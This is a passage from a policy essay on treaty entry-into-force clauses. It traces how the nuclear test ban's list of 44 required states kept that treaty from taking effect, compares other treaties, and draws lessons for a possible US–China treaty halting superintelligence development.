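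States initially disagreed about whose ratification the treaty should require. Japan suggested ratification by any 30 states, and Australia and Indonesia by any 60. Sweden's 1993 draft asked for 40, including the five recognised nuclear powers, and the United States also treated those five as the minimum. Britain, France, Russia and China wanted longer lists, based on the conference's membership or the IAEA's records. These lists would cover India, Israel and Pakistan without singling them out.

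Koplow reports that the test ban's negotiators wanted to avoid a risk they saw in the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which needed ratification by any 65 states. During the test ban talks, the convention was approaching that total without the United States or Russia, which had by far the largest chemical arsenals. The approaching deadline ended up helping to secure US ratification. The Clinton administration told the Senate that the United States would miss out on important posts and decisions if the convention started without it. The United States ratified in April 1997 and Russia soon followed, but by then the test ban's text was already final.

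China, Russia, Britain, Pakistan and Egypt pressed hardest for a strict list. Johnson gives them different motives:

- China did not want India to become a serious nuclear competitor.
- Russia wanted to be sure of China, and may have thought that China would not join without India.
- Egypt and other Arab states wanted to bind Israel.
- Pakistan was following its rivalry with India.
- Britain expected a strict clause to reassure Pakistan, whose signature would then leave India isolated.

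Of these five governments, only Britain's has a ratification that still stands. China and Egypt signed but never ratified, Russia withdrew its ratification, and Pakistan never signed. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice predicted something similar. In their model, states that intend to stay out may still vote for a demanding entry condition.

In March 1996 Britain proposed requiring ratification by only eight states, the five recognised nuclear powers plus India, Israel and Pakistan, but few governments liked the idea. Japan and South Africa feared that it would legitimise the Indian, Israeli and Pakistani programmes. Israel, which neither confirmed nor denied having nuclear weapons, expected more pressure if it appeared on such a short list, although it was willing to be one of more than 40. India objected to being singled out, and some of the recognised powers disliked sharing their special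 status. The other 36 states in Annex 2 are therefore there largely to avoid singling out the eight. Listing them also gave each of the 36 the power to block the treaty's entry into force, and three of them (Egypt, Iran and North Korea) have still not ratified.

### The softer clauses that negotiators rejected

American negotiators saw the danger of a rigid list and offered two alternatives. One would have brought the treaty into force once 95 per cent of the listed states had ratified it. The other would have held a "waiver conference" if the treaty was not in force two years after it opened for signature. The states that had ratified could then waive the remaining requirements, provided that all five recognised nuclear powers were among them. Mexico called this proviso "multi-hostage taking" because it left each of the five with a veto, and China complained that it discriminated against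 the five.

Australia proposed that each ratifying state could waive the condition for itself, as a 1967 Latin American treaty allows. Other delegations replied that that treaty relied on separate inspection arrangements between each state and the IAEA, whereas the test ban needed a shared monitoring network. Austria suggested that ratifying states could meet after two years and agree to apply the test ban provisionally. The United States objected that this would lack full legal force, so nobody could use it to inspect a suspected violator that refused to cooperate.

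With these questions still open, Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the final year of talks, issued a complete draft on 28 May 1996. It required ratification by the 37 states that were to host a primary seismic station or a radiation laboratory for the monitoring network. Ramaker later called this list a placeholder, but Russia declared it final, and China and Pakistan quickly endorsed it. Scientists had warned against tying the network to the politics of entry into force. The clause damaged the network before the treaty opened for signature, when India withdrew its stations on 26 June.

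India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, objected to the clause as coercion because it pressured a sovereign state to join. India also objected to the treaty itself, arguing that a test ban would freeze the existing nuclear powers' advantage unless they agreed to eliminate their weapons on a timetable. It had proposed ten years. Ghose warned several months in advance that India would not join without such a commitment, and said that any country insisting on India's ratification "did not want the Treaty to enter into force".

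On 20 June Ramaker offered a compromise that might have worked. If the 37 states had not all ratified within five years, 75 ratifications from any states would be enough. The treaty would then enter into force automatically unless a ratifying state asked for a conference, which could bring the treaty into force by a two-thirds vote. Any ratifying state that disagreed could defer its own membership. India, Israel, Japan and the United States showed interest, but China, Russia, Pakistan and Britain rejected the proposal outright.

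The negotiators had set themselves a deadline of 28 June. At a bad-tempered session on the evening of 26 June, the moderator asked each delegation whether it could accept the strict clause. According to Johnson, the diplomats thought they were being asked only whether their instructions told them to oppose it, so only India said no. President Clinton then persuaded the British prime minister, John Major, to be more flexible, but the new instructions reached Geneva too late. Ramaker replaced the list of monitoring states with the 44 and declared the negotiations over.

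India vetoed the text at the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus. Australia then took it to the UN General Assembly, where it passed on 10 September by 158 votes to 3. States thus adopted, over India's objection, a clause that requires India to ratify, but adopting it did nothing to get India to do so.

It is uncertain whether a treaty could have been agreed without the strict clause. A former US official told Johnson that Russia sent Washington a memo at the height of the dispute, proposing that if talks failed, the five recognised nuclear powers should conclude the treaty among themselves and then open it to others. If the official's recollection is right, Russia would have accepted a five-state condition. Ramaker apparently knew nothing of the memo, and American officials did not follow it up because they wanted a multilateral treaty.

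### Why they expected a short wait

Many governments accepted a condition that depended on India, but according to an account that Koplow cites, most negotiators did not imagine a delay of more than a few years. American officials hoped that international pressure would eventually bring in every state that mattered, and they feared that reopening the clause could lose the whole treaty. The partial test ban of 1963 was also an encouraging precedent, since it required ratification by only the three states that negotiated it and took effect within three months.

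The optimism looked reasonable at first. By March 1997, 142 states had signed the treaty. By 5 October 1999, 26 of the 44 required states had ratified it, based on the dates in *Draft Final Declaration and Measures to Promote the Entry into Force* (Conference on Facilitating the Entry into Force of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 2025). Eight days later, the US Senate rejected the treaty, with 48 votes in favour and 51 against. Approval required a two-thirds majority.

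### The nine missing states

Ten more required states ratified after the Senate vote, the last of them Indonesia in February 2012. Russia, one of the ten, has since withdrawn its ratification. In September 2025 the treaty had 187 signatures and 178 ratifications, including 35 of the required 44, according to *14th Article XIV Conference calls for renewed action for CTBT entry into force* (2025) from the CTBTO, the treaty's organisation in Vienna. On 7 July 2026, Tonga became the 179th state to ratify, according to the CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026). By September 2026 the treaty had 188 signatures but still lacked ratifications from nine required states.

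| Holdout | Status | Main obstacle or linkage |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed 1996 | Senate opposition |
| China | Signed 1996 | Some observers expect it to follow the United States |
| Russia | Signed 1996, ratified 2000, withdrew its ratification 2023 | Blames the United States for the deadlock |
| India | Not signed | Wanted a disarmament timetable and objected to being a required state |
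| Pakistan | Not signed | Waits for India |
| Israel | Signed 1996 | Supports the treaty but has set no date |
| Egypt | Signed 1996 | Wanted the treaty to bind Israel |
| Iran | Signed 1996 | Objected to the final text, including its terms on disarmament and verification |
| North Korea | Not signed | Tested six times between 2006 and 2017 |

American ratification would help but would probably not be enough. Koplow notes speculation that China, and perhaps Israel, would ratify soon after the United States. Even if they did, and Russia restored its ratification, five required states would still not have ratified. India and Pakistan would ratify only if their rivalry changed, and Koplow considered Iran and North Korea even less likely to ratify.

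Pakistan's behavior is hard to explain with the theory of conditional participation. Under Article XIV, the treaty could not enter into force without India's ratification, so Pakistan could have ratified without any risk of being bound before India. Britain had counted on this, yet Pakistan did not even sign. One possible reason is that signing alone would have obliged Pakistan not to defeat the treaty's purpose, and Pakistan carried out nuclear tests in May 1998, about two weeks after India did.

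The prospects for U.S. ratification have worsened. The Obama administration promised to try again, then acknowledged that it lacked the votes. Kimball (2025) reports in *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* that the Trump administration has declared it will not ask for the Senate's consent.

Russia ratified the test ban on 30 June 2000 and withdrew its ratification on 3 November 2023, but kept its signature. That put it in the same legal position as the United States, which has signed but not ratified, and cut the number of required states that had ratified from 36 to 35. The longer a treaty waits for its last required ratification, the more time earlier ratifiers have to withdraw.

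The conferences that Article XIV provides for, held every two years, have not broken the deadlock. Governments use them to issue a declaration, appoint coordinators and encourage the missing states to ratify, but they cannot waive the condition. They also cannot impose sanctions, because Ramaker gave assurances against them in an attempt to satisfy India. Seven conferences have met since Indonesia ratified. No other required state has ratified since then, and one has withdrawn its ratification. China, Egypt and Israel spoke in support of the treaty's purpose at the 2025 conference.

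### What works without entry into force

The treaty has achieved a great deal even though it has not entered into force. In November 1996 its signatories set up a Preparatory Commission to build the monitoring network in advance, because the treaty requires its verification system to be ready on the day it enters into force. An AI treaty could include the same requirement, which would give signatories a reason to train inspectors and build equipment while ratification was pending.

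The planned monitoring network has 337 facilities in 89 countries: 321 stations and 16 laboratories. The stations detect seismic waves, underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive particles. By September 2025, 307 of the facilities had been certified. The network was already working in 2006, when 20 stations detected North Korea's first nuclear test although only 60 per cent of the system was complete.

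Data sharing and funding have been less reliable. Koplow found in 2017 that China, Egypt, India, Iran and Pakistan had been slow to set up their planned stations or unwilling to share data from them before entry into force. As of 2007, some 42 states had never paid their dues. Funding problems now threaten monitoring, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026).

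The countries that used to test have also stopped. Before the treaty they had set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions, but only North Korea has tested this century. The treaty explains at most part of this change, because the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States carried out their last tests between 1990 and 1992, before the negotiations began. China carried out its last test on 29 July 1996, when the treaty text was almost final, and announced that it would stop from the next day.

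In 2016 the five recognised nuclear powers jointly stated that a nuclear explosion "would defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty, and the UN Security Council endorsed their view. Signatories' interim duty under the Vienna Convention therefore has a definite meaning, which is rare for a pending treaty. But the duty may be weakening. At least one lawyer has argued that the long delay undermines it, and it is unclear whether the United States ended its own duty by deciding not to seek ratification.

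The test ban mainly lacks on-site inspections because it is not in force. A state that suspects a secret test must ask the treaty's Executive Council for an inspection, and at least 30 of the council's 51 members must agree. According to the treaty text in NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), only parties can sit on the council. Until the treaty enters into force, there is no council, so nobody can order an inspection. The Preparatory Commission can write manuals and hold exercises, but it cannot send inspectors to a suspicious site.

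### The new threats to test

This gap has become much more serious since October 2025, when President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that it was unclear whether Trump meant explosions or missile flights, and later statements from the vice-president and the secretary of defense did not settle it. Russia also threatened to resume testing. Lederer (2026) reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that Trump accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which both deny.

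The accusations concern very small explosions, which the monitoring network might miss. On-site inspections are partly meant to resolve such disputes. Without them, nobody can confirm or dismiss the suspicion, and it has become an argument for testing again. Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) describes a possible substitute: in 2023 the United States proposed that it, Russia and China observe each other's smaller nuclear experiments with radiation detectors. It also reports that the Trump administration took no active steps towards explosive testing in 2026, although the association believes the White House is still exploring its options. According to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), Russian officials blame the United States for the treaty's failure to enter into force, and the voluntary halt to testing is now in doubt.

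The same gap would do more harm to a superintelligence treaty. Seismologists can detect most nuclear tests from another continent, but a training run produces no seismic signal. Checking a limit on training depends much more on access to data centres, so there would be few ways to verify compliance with an AI treaty until its inspectors could start work.

### Did the clause cause the failure?

Because of the clause, the treaty binds none of the 179 states that have ratified it. A different clause might still not have brought in the states that matter most. One way to test this is to apply the conditions negotiators considered in the 1990s to the ratifications governments actually made.

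| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| All 44 states in Annex 2 | Not in force; nine missing |
| The eight nuclear-capable states | Not in force; six missing |
| The five recognised nuclear powers | Not in force; the United States, China and now Russia missing |
| 95 per cent of the 44 | Not in force; it needs 42, and the highest total was 36 |
| Ramaker's fallback of 75 states | Possible from March 2002; 148 states had ratified by the end of 2008 |
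| Any 65 states, as India proposed in August 1996 | In force by mid-2009 at the latest |
| Any 30 states | In force by January 2001 at the latest |

The dates in the last two rows assume the same 180-day wait, and they are the latest possible dates. For example, 30 of the Annex 2 states had ratified by July 2000, and ratifications by countries outside Annex 2 would also have counted.

A clause requiring only the five recognised nuclear powers to ratify would therefore also have failed to bring the treaty into force, although the other 39 states on the list made its position worse. Both American alternatives would have failed too, because the waiver conference could not act until all five had ratified.

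A five-power clause would still have left the treaty much closer to entering into force, only two ratifications short between June 2000 and November 2023. An American president could then have told the Senate that its consent, if China followed, would bring the ban into force. No president has been able to say that under Annex 2. India might also have kept its monitoring stations in the network and not blocked the text in Geneva, since its ratification would no longer have been required.

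The table rests on the doubtful assumption that governments would have ratified on the same dates under any clause. Russia might not have ratified in 2000 if doing so had bound it without binding the United States and China. If the treaty had been about to take effect without the United States, Clinton could have used the argument that worked for the Chemical Weapons Convention. That argument might have won over some senators, but the treaty was nearly twenty votes short.

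India would probably have stayed out even if the treaty had not named it. It had refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty for decades, and a short-lived government reportedly authorised nuclear tests in May 1996, during the talks. But naming India made things harder. George Perkovich, an American analyst, warned negotiators that June that the clause would make the treaty an explosive issue in Indian politics, and that depending on a country unlikely to sign was self-defeating. Pakistan's refusal followed from India's. North Korea, which tested six times, was very unlikely to join under a different entry clause.

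The clause has kept the treaty from entering into force, prevented its inspections and reduced India's cooperation, but it probably isn't why the United States and China haven't ratified. Without the clause, willing states could have had a working treaty years ago, and Koplow proposes a second agreement that would let them have one now. Such a treaty would not bind the United States or China, the two countries whose participation matters most for a superintelligence treaty.

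The test ban also shows how a named-state condition can stop putting pressure on the named states to ratify. After 1998, every country except North Korea had stopped testing, so the required states had little to fear from going without the treaty. The United States and China got most of what the treaty promised without ratifying it.

An AI treaty could face the same problem. If the United States and China halted large training runs while ratification was pending, delay would be far less dangerous, but each government would also have less reason to ratify. They could agree that the halt would lapse on a fixed date unless both had ratified. That would keep some pressure on them, but it would also set a date for the race to resume.

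## Choose which states to name, and how to name them

A treaty can name required states and still take effect quickly if the list is short. Four major treaties named three to five states, and all entered into force within three years.

| Treaty | Ratifications required | Wait after signature | Notable absentees, and when they joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations Charter (1945) | China, France, the Soviet Union, Britain, the United States and a majority of the other signatories | 4 months | Italy 1955, Japan 1956, the two German states 1973 |
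| Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963) | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain | 66 days | France and China never |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | The same three states and 40 others | 20 months | China and France 1992; India, Israel and Pakistan never |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | 22 states, including the same three | Almost 3 years | France and China 1984; Israel never |

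The Limited (or Partial) Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Under Article III, as reproduced in NTI's *Partial Test Ban Treaty* (1963), the treaty needed ratification by only three "Original Parties" to take effect. Other states could join at once. South Africa did so on the day the treaty took effect, according to the UK government's *UK Depositary Status List*.

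Koplow writes that France and China were unlikely to join the 1963 treaty soon and that the negotiators were not inclined to wait for them. France, China and North Korea have still not joined. All three are listed in the later test ban's Annex 2, so the 1963 treaty, which has about 125 parties, would still not be in force if it had used that list.

The drawback of leaving France and China off the list was that both tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere after the treaty took effect. France did so until 1974. China exploded its first nuclear weapon in October 1964, a year after the treaty took effect, and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1980. The treaty was still worth having, because every state that stopped testing in the air reduced the fallout. However, a single state outside a halt to superintelligence could undo it. The 1963 precedent therefore supports leaving a state off the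 list only if that state is well behind the frontier.

These precedents also make short lists look slightly more effective than they are. The three states named in 1963 had negotiated the text among themselves and wanted it, so they would probably have ratified under any clause. Ratification also didn't guarantee compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention required the Soviet Union to ratify but had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining.

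A long list can also succeed. The 1990 treaty on conventional armed forces in Europe required ratification by all 22 states named in its preamble, and it took effect in 1992. Those states belonged to two military alliances that had negotiated limits on tanks, artillery, aircraft and other equipment as a single bargain, so each had a direct interest in the others ratifying. Most of the 44 states in Annex 2 had no such stake in the test ban.

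### What each extra name costs

If each required state has a 0.9 probability of ratifying and decides independently, the probability that all *n* ratify is 0.9ⁿ. The table also gives the range of possible probabilities if the decisions are linked but each state still has a 0.9 chance overall.

| Required states | All ratify, if independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
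| 5 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 44 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.90 |

If 44 states decided independently, about 40 would ratify on average, and the treaty would still almost certainly not enter into force. For an even chance, each state would have to be 98.4 per cent likely to ratify.

The highest figures apply when refusals always come together, so that either every named state ratifies or none does. The lowest apply when no two states ever refuse together, so that each refusal blocks a treaty that all the others would have ratified. With two named states the range is narrow, and a drafter hardly needs to know how their decisions are linked, but with 44 the range covers almost every possible value.

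Governments watch whether others ratify, which can help or hurt a treaty's chances. Suppose China will certainly ratify once the United States does, and never before. The chance that both ratify is then 0.9, the same as for the United States alone, so naming China does not make entry into force less likely. But if each will ratify only after the other, the treaty never takes effect, even if each would be 90 per cent likely to ratify once the other had. This waiting lowers each state's chance of ratifying to zero. The table leaves this out because it fixes that chance at 0.9.

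Under a named-state condition, ratifying first is politically awkward but not legally dangerous, and governments can avoid the awkwardness by depositing their ratifications together. The United States deposited its ratification of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty in Washington, London and Moscow on 10 October, the day the treaty took effect. Argentina, Brazil and Chile stayed outside Latin America's nuclear-weapon-free zone for years, then coordinated to bring its treaty into force for themselves in 1994. The United States and China could agree on a date for a joint deposit when they sign an AI treaty.

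### Ways to name a state

The simplest method is to name the states in the article itself. For example, the article could read, "This treaty shall enter into force 30 days after the People's Republic of China and the United States of America have both deposited their instruments of ratification." Anyone can check whether the two states have met this condition. However, it openly gives two governments a special status, which others may resent.

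The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention named states more tactfully, by making the three key states depositaries and requiring the depositaries to ratify. An administrative duty is easier to accept than a label as a problem state, and depositaries need not be powerful. The 1992 Open Skies treaty, which allows observation flights over its members' territory, required 20 ratifications, including those of its depositaries, Canada and Hungary.

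This method suits an AI treaty badly. A depositary is supposed to be impartial, and it decides whether a document counts. If Washington and Beijing were both depositaries, they could keep conflicting lists of parties, most obviously over Taiwan. An existing AI body would not be an easy substitute either. The World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries signed a treaty to create in July 2026, is based in Shanghai (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). It would be safer to make the UN Secretary-General the depositary and name the two required states in the text.

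A third method is an objective criterion fixed on a date, such as "every state where a developer had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations by 1 January 2027". The test ban's drafters used one to build Annex 2. Negotiators then don't have to single anyone out, but the criterion can include states whose ratification isn't needed. For AI, it would also depend on figures that companies keep secret, and a government could escape the list by under-reporting. A drafter who wants a criterion should apply it before the text is final and list the resulting states by name, as Annex 2 does, so that the depositary never has to work out which states qualify.

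The last option is to require ratification by some number of states from a list, and the best example comes from deep-seabed mining. The United States and other industrial countries disliked the mining rules in the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention. By July 1994 the convention had 61 ratifications, all but one from developing countries, according to the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the Council* (1994). Governments then wrote a second agreement that revised the rules to bring the industrial countries in. If it had required only a total number of ratifications, this agreement could have entered into force without them.

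Article 6 of the UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994) therefore set three requirements:

- Forty states had to consent to be bound.
- At least seven of them had to come from a defined group of states with a stake in seabed mining.
- At least five of those seven had to be developed states.

A 1982 resolution, printed in the United Nations' *List of Documents*, defined the group. It named eleven states: Belgium, Canada, France, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, the Soviet Union, Britain, the United States and West Germany. A developing state could also qualify if it, or a company it controlled, had spent at least $30 million on exploring the seabed before 1 January 1985.

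According to the United Nations' depositary record, *Agreement relating to the Implementation of Part XI*, forty states had consented to the agreement by September 1995, but only two of them, Germany and Italy, were developed states from the group. France followed in April 1996 and Japan in June. The Netherlands became the fifth such state on 28 June, and the agreement entered into force 30 days later. The group requirement had delayed it by about ten months.

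In return, the agreement took effect with several of the states that could mine the seabed, and none of them could block it alone. Russia and Britain joined in 1997, Belgium in 1998 and Canada in 2003. The United States signed in 1994 but has never ratified, although negotiators had rewritten the rules largely to satisfy it. If the clause had required all eleven named states to ratify, the agreement would still not be in force.

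The agreement also set a deadline for the group's seven ratifications, though not for the total of 40. States could apply the agreement provisionally from November 1994, but provisional application would have ended in November 1998 if the group had not supplied its seven.

This method makes entry into force much more likely. If eleven states each have an independent 0.9 chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them do is 0.31, while the chance that at least seven do is 0.997. But the method only makes sense when the listed states can stand in for one another. Five developed countries with mining companies could give the seabed agreement enough money and credibility, and it did not much matter which five. The United States and China cannot replace each other in a halt to frontier AI, because either could break it alone, so a condition that required only one of them to ratify would be useless.

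### Which states an AI treaty should name

Among the main candidates, only the United States and China pass the test that the other states would rather have no treaty than be bound by one without them.

| Candidate | Harm if it stays outside | Risk from giving it blocking power | Require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Could undo the halt at once | High, but the treaty is not worth having without it | Yes |
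| China | Could undo the halt in about a year | High, but the treaty is not worth having without it | Yes |
| Netherlands, Japan, South Korea | Could supply new chip factories or parts to outsiders, over several years | Could trade ratification for relief in export disputes | No |
| Large data-centre hosts | Chips already there could escape inspection | The list would soon be out of date | No |
| European Union | Gaps in supply controls and inspections | Slow procedures, possibly in every member state | No |

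**The United States and China** are the only two states whose absence would defeat the treaty almost immediately. Naming both also fits current diplomacy. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and set up a channel for AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A dialogue is far from a treaty, and the United States has a poor record on ratification. It has ratified neither the test ban nor the seabed agreement, while China ratified the seabed agreement in under two years. Leaving the United States off the list would not solve this, because China would then have to accept a halt while the United States, which leads in AI, carried on.

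A treaty could name the states that chip production depends on. The Netherlands has ASML, whose lithography machines print the circuits on advanced chips. Japan supplies other chip-making equipment and materials. MIRI also identifies high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, as a bottleneck. South Korean companies make most of this memory.

If one of these states stayed outside, it could sell chipmaking equipment to countries that had not joined. The damage would be slow, because a new buyer would have to build factories and learn to run them before it had chips to train on, and the two largest markets would already be inside the treaty. Members could respond in the meantime, for instance by withholding the American light sources and German optics that ASML's most advanced machines depend on.

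Blocking power would be very valuable to the Netherlands at the moment. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would impose American restrictions on allies' chip-making equipment for China unless they tightened their own controls. In November 2026 the Dutch government called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). A week later the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said that the country "will not be dictated to", according to *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026). He warned that ASML might be unable to do any business in China.

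The US bill to restrict the Dutch company ASML also targets Japan. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper that draws on Reuters and Bloomberg, reported that the Dutch were working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop the bill and might consider countermeasures. If the AI treaty needed Dutch ratification, the Dutch government could ask Washington to drop the bill first. The request might be reasonable, but it would delay a treaty against superintelligence until a trade dispute was settled.

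Even friendly states can be slow to ratify. The Netherlands and South Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1975, and Japan in 1976. If that treaty had required all three to ratify, it would have taken effect six years later than it did. All three have ratified the test ban, so they would probably join an AI treaty eventually. That makes it less necessary to name them, and leaving them unnamed keeps them from delaying the start.

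A drafter who still wants a guarantee from this group could borrow the seabed formula. With the same 0.9 chance for each state, acting independently, the odds are:

| Required states | Probability of entry into force |
|---|---|
| The United States and China | 0.81 |
| Those two and any two of the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | 0.79 |
| All five | 0.59 |

On these numbers, requiring "any two of three" would do little to hinder entry into force. But it guarantees less than it appears to, because the three countries control different parts of the supply chain and are poor substitutes for each other. If the Netherlands does not ratify, for example, the members have no other source of the most advanced lithography machines and no inspectors at ASML. It is better to agree export controls with each country separately, before the treaty takes effect if possible.

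Scher and colleagues offer another inducement, a seat on their Executive Council, which could later admit states with "specific leverage over AI development". They also say the agreement will be most flexible if few parties must approve changes to it. A seat with a vote but no veto would give the Netherlands or Japan a reason to join without letting either stop the treaty from entering into force.

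**Data-centre hosts.** Gulf states such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are building very large data centres, and many other countries host smaller ones. A host outside the treaty could refuse inspectors, and a company might move a forbidden training run there. This gap could open faster than one in the chip supply chain because the hardware is already installed. But much of the equipment belongs to American companies or needs American export licences. The treaty can require each party to control its companies' training runs abroad and to ship chips only to sites that accept inspection.

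A list of host countries would also go out of date quickly. A large data centre takes only a year or two to build, so the most important hosts might change between signature and entry into force. If a country outside the United States and China controlled enough chips to overtake a leader that had halted, it would belong on the list for that reason, regardless of who had paid for the data centres.

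The European Union can ratify some treaties in its own right, as it did with the Council of Europe's AI convention. But its member states keep responsibility for national security, so EU ratification alone might not cover a military AI programme in France or Germany. Requiring its 27 member states to ratify too would add 27 more opportunities for delay. Under the seabed agreement, the EU completed its formalities in April 1998, almost two years after the agreement took effect. Denmark, the last of the 15 states that were EU members in 1998, did not ratify until November 2004.

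The EU should therefore be able to join, and its obligations should cover the matters it controls, such as trade rules. A drafter should also state whether the EU's ratification counts separately from those of its members. Otherwise the depositary may have to decide whether the EU's ratification adds zero, one or 27 to the total.

### Bring in Taiwan without naming it

Taiwan matters more to the treaty than any other chip-making economy, because its factories could supply anyone if they stayed outside the controls. But most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, and China claims it as part of its territory. China would almost certainly refuse to ratify a treaty that listed Taiwan as a required state, so the clause would keep out one of the two countries the treaty most needs.

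An AI treaty would need both Beijing and Taiwan to join, and the 1963 test ban is a limited precedent for that. It had three depositaries, so a government that one of them did not recognise could join through another. The UK Parliament's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* lists the "Republic of China", Taiwan's formal name, among the parties to the Washington version. But Beijing never joined, so it did not have to accept Taiwan as a fellow party. The UN Secretary-General could not accept a ratification from Taipei, because the General Assembly decided in 1971 that the government in Beijing is China's only representative at the UN.

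Precedents that include both governments are more useful:

- **World Trade Organization:** Taiwan joined in January 2002 as a "separate customs territory", three weeks after China.
- **Pacific tuna fisheries:** a convention of 2000 lets a "fishing entity" accept its rules in a written document. Taiwan takes part on these terms alongside China. A fishing entity could do so only once the convention was in force, so Taiwan could not delay its start.
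- **Nuclear safeguards:** international inspectors visit Taiwan's nuclear facilities under an arrangement that also involves the United States, although Taiwan has no seat at the IAEA.

An AI treaty could create a similar category, perhaps a "chip-producing entity", which would accept inspections and export rules without any statement about its legal status. The fisheries model would work except for its timing. If Taiwan could accept the treaty's chip controls only after entry into force, those controls would have a gap from the first day, so Taiwan's undertaking should be ready beforehand.

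The clause can leave the coverage of Taiwan's factories to the United States and China. If the treaty cannot enter into force without both states, either can withhold ratification until the factories are covered. This avoids giving Taipei formal power to block the treaty. Beijing could hold up the treaty over the wording of the arrangement, but it would have that power anyway as a required state. The two governments should therefore settle the wording before they sign.

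### Lists that age and states that resent them

Names can go out of date while a treaty is pending. Annex 2 of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty still lists Zaire, which became the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 1997. The UN Charter still names the Republic of China and the Soviet Union, although the People's Republic took over China's seat in 1971 and Russia took over the Soviet seat in 1991. The Soviet Union broke up before the treaty on conventional forces in Europe took effect, and diplomats had to divide the Soviet arms limits among several new countries. A short clause can provide that a required state's legal successor takes its place. If a state splits, the clause should identify the successor by what matters to the treaty, such as control of the largest AI data centres.

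Changes in capability are harder to handle. Four countries had tested nuclear weapons when the Limited Test Ban Treaty took effect, and a year later there were five. The ranking of AI developers can change faster than that. If a third country reached the frontier while the United States and China were still waiting to ratify, a rule that automatically added it to the list would give it a veto over a treaty it had not helped to negotiate. It is safer to keep the list fixed and let either of the original two delay its ratification if the newcomer makes the treaty too dangerous.

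Removing a name is less risky, because it takes away a veto without creating one. The treaty could let the other named states drop one that had fallen far behind, if they all agreed. The original text must include this power and allow its use before entry into force, because the ordinary amendment procedure is not available until then. The power would rarely be useful with only two named states, since dropping either would change the whole purpose of the treaty, but it matters more if negotiators insist on five or ten.

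Naming a state can cause resentment and give it a reason to refuse, as India's objection to being a required state for the test ban shows. Negotiators could avoid this by listing only states that agree to be listed. A refusal would help them judge whether a government will ratify, and it is better to learn that before the text is final. India would not have been in Annex 2 under this rule. Consent does not guarantee ratification, since the United States and China both accepted the test ban's list and then failed to ratify.

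Other states may object for the opposite reason. Some did in the test ban talks, because a place on the list looked like a reward. They would have some grounds, since the 1963 treaty permanently lets each of its three Original Parties veto any amendment. An AI treaty could limit the special role of the United States and China to the entry-into-force clause and decide separately who may veto later changes. That would make the list easier for other governments to accept, though the two powers may well demand a veto too.

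## Consider a threshold based on shares, as in trade, shipping and climate treaties

Negotiators who cannot agree on a list of required states can instead set a threshold weighted by trade, emissions or some other quantity. If the threshold is high enough, the treaty cannot enter into force without the largest states, even though it does not name them. But the threshold can also give blocking power to a state the drafters had hardly considered, as happened with Russia under the Kyoto Protocol.

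### When a share becomes a veto

Suppose a treaty enters into force only when the ratifying states hold at least a share *t* of the total. A state with share *s* can block it if all the others together hold less than *t*, that is, if 1 − *s* < *t*. A state therefore needs more than 15 per cent of the total to block a treaty with an 85 per cent threshold, and more than 45 per cent if the threshold is 55 per cent.

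A treaty with threshold *t* can enter into force even if states with a combined share of up to 1 − *t* refuse to ratify. If states with a combined share *r* have already refused, another state can block the treaty once its own share exceeds 1 − *t* − *r*. A state can therefore gain blocking power when another state refuses, even if its own share stays the same.

A threshold is also less precise than a list. To make a state with a 20 per cent share indispensable, drafters must set *t* above 80 per cent. That makes every larger state indispensable too, which the drafters may want, but it also lets any group of small states with a combined share of 20 per cent keep the treaty out of force.

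### How the American refusal made Russia decisive

The Kyoto Protocol set emission limits for industrialised countries. According to the United Nations depositary record, it could enter into force only after at least 55 states had ratified it, and the industrialised states among them had to account for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. A table in the climate convention's conference report, UNFCCC (1997), fixed the shares in advance. The United States had 36.1 per cent, Russia 17.4, Japan 8.5 and Germany 7.4.

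No state could block the protocol alone when governments adopted it in December 1997. That changed as states dropped out.

| States refusing | Share still available | Who else could block alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | Nobody |
| United States | 63.9% | Russia |
| United States and Australia | 61.8% | Russia, Japan and Germany |

President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in March 2001, and Australia did not ratify it until December 2007. Germany and Japan ratified within a week of each other in mid-2002, but the protocol still needed Russia's ratification to enter into force.

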